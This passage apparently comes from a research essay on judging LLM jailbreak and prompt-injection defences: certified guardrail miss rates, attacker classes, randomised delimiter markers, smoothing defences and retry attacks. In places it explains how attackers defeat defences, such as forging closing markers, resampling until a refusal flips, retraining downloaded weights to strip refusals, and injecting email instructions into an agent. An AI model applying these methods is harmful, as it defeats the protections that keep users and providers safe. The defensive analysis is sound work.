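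External regret requires no assumptions about attackers' motives or memory, while no procedure can guarantee low policy regret against attackers who never forget. A provider can still use both measures. If staff are choosing between two repairs for a jailbreak that is already circulating, replaying logged attacks is a quick and mostly fair test, because those attacks exist whichever repair they choose. If they are deciding how much a refusal should explain, the attackers' reaction matters most, so they need to estimate policy regret with live trials that last long enough for attackers to adapt.

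Premise 2 also fails if nobody can undo the harm. Even when repairs are possible, a provider can have no regret and still have a very high loss if all its alternatives are bad. In both cases, the provider needs a limit on the loss itself.

### An absolute limit on missed attacks

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, set such a limit for guardrails. Their guardrail is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to block or allow each input. The provider decides what share of attacks the guardrail may miss, and a procedure called CPS then looks for suitable instructions:

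1. Generate 20 candidate sets of instructions from one collection of labelled examples.
2. Test each candidate on a separate collection of attacks, and calculate an upper confidence limit for its miss rate. The calculation allows for the chance that one of 20 candidates looks good by luck.
3. Discard every candidate whose upper limit is above the permitted share.
4. Choose the remaining candidate that lets through the most harmless inputs. If none remains, return nothing.

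Another procedure, CRISP, also uses the test results to guide further rewriting, but restricts the information the search receives from them so that the statistics stay valid. With CRISP's instructions and a limit of 10 per cent, a GPT-5.4 mini guardrail missed 1 per cent of prompt injections in new tests and let through 78 per cent of harmless inputs. With a limit of 30 per cent, it missed 18 per cent and let through 89 per cent.

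This guarantee doesn't depend on how well any alternative would have done, but it assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the test attacks. Jawad and colleagues state that it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. Low limits also require a great deal of testing, so the method is practical for common abuse but not for rare catastrophes. At Jawad and colleagues' confidence level of 90 per cent, a CPS candidate that misses nothing needs 51 test attacks to certify a limit of 10 per cent, but about 5.3 million to certify one in a million.

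### Three classes of attacker

How well a defence does depends on what its attackers know. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, distinguish three classes:

- A defence-unaware attacker writes jailbreaks for the bare model and doesn't know that it has a defence.
- A defence-aware attacker knows that there is a defence but not the exact rule it uses.
- A rule-aware attacker knows the exact rule and can optimise attacks against it.

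Their own defence inserts punctuation into each prompt according to a fixed rule, which they found with an evolutionary search. Across 33 models, it reduced the share of attacks that got the most severe kind of answer from 49.8 to 26.9 per cent, with little effect on short harmless questions. They tested it only against attackers who didn't know about it and had targeted the undefended model, so the result can help compare external regret but doesn't show what attacks the defence would induce.

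### Downloadable weights

Anyone who downloads a model can become a rule-aware attacker, practise attacks in private, and keep using the same version after the developer releases a fixed one. The developer sees few of the failures and can't repair the downloaded copies, so the argument for no-regret guarantees doesn't apply. A developer can still learn from one release to the next, but improving the second release doesn't undo the harm from the first.

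The equilibrium condition is of little use when attackers can download a model and retrain it to remove its refusals, although the first two premises of the argument for equilibrium hold. If attackers can easily do this to every candidate, all the candidates have about the same loss and meet the condition. How much harm each model could do without its refusals still matters. The developer should therefore compare the candidates by their losses against rule-aware attackers, and include keeping the weights private as one of the alternatives.

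### A monitored service

The argument for no regret applies to a provider that runs the model on its own computers. Attackers see the model's answers but not its weights. The provider can replay logged attacks and repair a guardrail within hours, as Sangfor does. With low external regret, the provider soon stops losing to attacks that an available guardrail would have caught. It may still lose to attacks that nobody notices, and to new ones while staff work on a repair.

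The provider also sees many of the failed attempts, so it can slow down or close accounts with many refusals. Policy regret counts the attacks this prevents, but external regret does not, because they never appear in the logs.

Stopping attackers early can make a large difference. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each harmful goal has its own fixed chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The share of goals that attackers haven't achieved after N tries then falls roughly as N^(−a), where a is small if many goals have a chance close to zero. Using 100 tries per goal, they predicted success rates after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler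 method.

With a = 0.4, a value used in a simulation, making ten times as many tries cuts the share of unachieved goals by about 60 per cent. If 80 per cent of goals remain unachieved after 10 tries, only about 32 per cent remain unachieved after 100. A provider that cuts attackers off after 10 tries would therefore prevent many successes, if the attackers can't open new accounts.

Feng and colleagues also found that one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth. The ranking of two defences could reverse in the same way, so a provider should compare them over as many tries as attackers are likely to make.

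### An agent that can take irreversible actions

Suppose an agent can transfer money or delete records, and an attacker hides instructions in an email the agent reads. The agent can satisfy both criteria and still make a ruinous transfer. Noticing the transfer immediately doesn't help if the provider can't reverse it.

The provider needs a limit on the chance of any such failure during the whole deployment. A guardrail that misses 10 per cent of attacks falls far short of this, because ten independent attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success.

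It is probably easier to reduce the number of irreversible decisions that depend on the model. The provider can require a person's approval for large transfers, or keep deleted records for a month. It can then use a no-regret procedure for the actions it can reverse. The catastrophe models in which an agent asks for help support this approach, though their guarantees are too weak to determine how often a language model should ask.

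### A service that randomises its defence

A service can also pick its defence at random for each request. This helps only if attackers can't see which defence was picked, as in the game with two weak points. Similarly, guarantees that depend on hidden randomness don't hold when forecasts leak.

The sensor example shows how much the defender gains from secrecy. Suppose the defender places the sensor on each route half the time. An attacker who knows this but not the current placement expects to gain 1 from each route, so it attacks both. The defender detects one attack and misses the other, for a total of 0 instead of −1. If the attacker sees the placement first, the total is −1 again. Lin, Zhang and colleagues point out that whenever the attacker sees each draw, the defender gets an average of the results of its fixed choices, which can't be better than the best of them.

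*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a language model application. The application places untrusted text between two markers and tells the model to ignore any instructions there. An attacker who knows the markers can imitate the closing one, so that instructions after it seem to come from the developer. To prevent this, the application picks a new pair of markers from a list for every request.

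An attacker who knows the whole list still has to guess the pair. With 100 pairs, and a 5 per cent chance that an attack works despite a wrong guess, the chance of success per try is

1/100 + 99/100 × 5% = 5.95%.

Most of this risk comes from attacks that work without the right guess, so a longer list alone wouldn't reduce it much. The calculation also covers only one try. If tries are independent, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 12 tries and a 99.8 per cent chance within 100.

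### Smoothing and the disrupt-and-rectify guarantee

Smoothing combines many random draws instead of relying on one. An image classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and takes a majority vote. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that this kind of noise doesn't carry over directly to text, which consists of separate symbols. SmoothLLM, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), instead changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's answers. This works against jailbreaks that depend on exact wording.

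SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attack success falls gradually as more characters change, and replaced this assumption with one that allows a small probability that the attack still succeeds.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that makes the altered prompts readable again:

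1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change some characters or words in each.
2. Rewrite each copy in normal language, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it.
3. Give each copy to the model and record whether it refuses.
4. Refuse the request if at least half of the answers are refusals.

The rewriting makes the defence less disruptive for honest users. On an instruction-following test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 63.2 per cent without a defence, 61.2 per cent with the best version of this defence and 44.0 per cent with SmoothLLM.

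For the guarantee, suppose that the model refuses each copy independently with probability r. The service then refuses the request with probability at least 1 − ε if

r ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)).

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. With ten copies and ε = 5 per cent, the condition requires r to be at least 89 per cent, although an exact calculation shows that 70 per cent is enough. Because r can't exceed 100 per cent, the inequality can't give a guarantee above about 99.3 per cent for ten copies.

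The guarantee depends on the assumption about r. If r is below one half, voting usually helps the attacker. For example, when the model refuses each of ten copies 30 per cent of the time, the service refuses the request only 15 per cent of the time. Lin, Niu and colleagues assume that r rises at some minimum rate as the defence changes more of the prompt. An attacker who knows the rule would try to break this assumption by writing a prompt whose persuasive story still works after misspelling and paraphrase.

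They also tested the defence with a version of PAIR that attacked the defended model directly. This attack succeeded between 2 and 22 per cent of the time on four models, compared with 8 to 60 per cent against SmoothLLM. But Reš and colleagues cite other adaptive attacks that mostly succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against SmoothLLM. The PAIR results may therefore greatly understate what a determined attacker could do.

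### Retrying until the draw is favourable

Even without a randomised defence, language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. Their evaluator model found no successes with one answer per request, but counted half of the requests as successful with 100 answers per request. Some of these may be false alarms, because the evaluator had more chances to err.

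In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in image classifiers. If a classifier is right with probability p on each fresh draw of noise, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. If it uses the same noise every time, repeating an image never changes the result. In their tests, fixing the noise usually caused little or no loss of robustness to ordinary attacks, and where there was a loss, alternating between three noise patterns restored it. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible.

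Whether that advice holds for jailbreaks depends on the attacker. Suppose a service has 100 versions of a defence, and each version has one attack that works on it but fails on all the others. The service either picks one version in secret and keeps it, or draws a new version for every request. The table gives the chance of at least one success in 100 tries.

| Attacker | One fixed version | New version each time |
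|---|---|---|
| Unaware, repeats a single attack | 1% | 63% |
| Defence-aware, tries all 100 attacks in turn | 100% | 63% |
| Rule-aware, knows the fixed version or the odds of each draw | 100%, on the first try | 63% |

New draws help an attacker who keeps repeating one prompt but hinder one who searches systematically. They also make a success less useful. An attack that works once against a fixed version will keep working, and the attacker can share it. With new draws, each further success takes another 100 tries on average.

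Randomising can reduce total ordinary abuse, but it only delays a patient attacker who needs a single success. An equilibrium mixture that limits only the expected loss per attempt doesn't solve this problem, because the attacker can keep trying until the draw is favourable.

The disrupt-and-rectify guarantee has the same limitation, because it applies to only one request. With ten copies and r = 70 per cent, a prompt gets through 4.7 per cent of the time and has a 99 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries. With 173 copies, the chance is at most one in a million per request and one in 10,000 over 100 tries. But ten copies already increased the response time from 0.7 to 7.7 seconds in one test, and adding copies doesn't help if r is below one half.

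A service could instead calculate each draw from the prompt and a secret key, so that repeating the exact prompt always gives the same result. But an attacker could get a new draw by changing one character of the prompt.

The alternative is to make each try less likely to work. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method cut the share of harmful goals attackers achieved against Llama 2-7B from 98 to 14 per cent, even when they could try 7,200 random variations of each prompt. Jawad and colleagues tested guardrails that always make the same decision on the same input. When attackers had up to 100 tries, CRISP's strictest instructions for GPT-4o mini let through at most 7 per cent of prompt injections, compared with 80 per cent for instructions from a method that optimises average performance. But the strictest instructions also blocked 42 per cent of harmless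 inputs.

### What each criterion secures

In the following table, "no regret" means no external regret.

| Deployment condition | Equilibrium condition | No regret | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers know the exact defence, including any draw | No alternative does better on the resulting attacks, but one might provoke weaker attacks | No general guarantee for an arbitrary set of models | The lowest loss against rule-aware attackers |
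| Attackers see only the answers | The same, until attackers learn more | Nearly the best available record on the attacks that came | Live trials to estimate policy regret, and limits on retries |
| The developer can't update the defence | No reason to wish for retraining on current attacks, but the loss may be high | Nothing useful, since the developer makes only one choice | The lowest-loss choice before release |
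| The provider can update within hours | Stability only until attackers find something new | A good average record, apart from losses during repairs | Fast repairs, and live trials for lasting changes |
| The provider detects most failures | A check that uses real losses | A guarantee about real losses | Policy regret, if attackers react |
| Many failures go unnoticed | A check that a bad model may pass | A guarantee about recorded losses only | Independent ways to find failures |
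| The provider can reverse the harm | No limit on total harm | Total harm close to that of the best alternative on the same attacks | At least one good alternative |
| The harm is irreversible | No protection from the first failure | No protection from the first failure | An absolute limit on the chance of any failure, or human approval |
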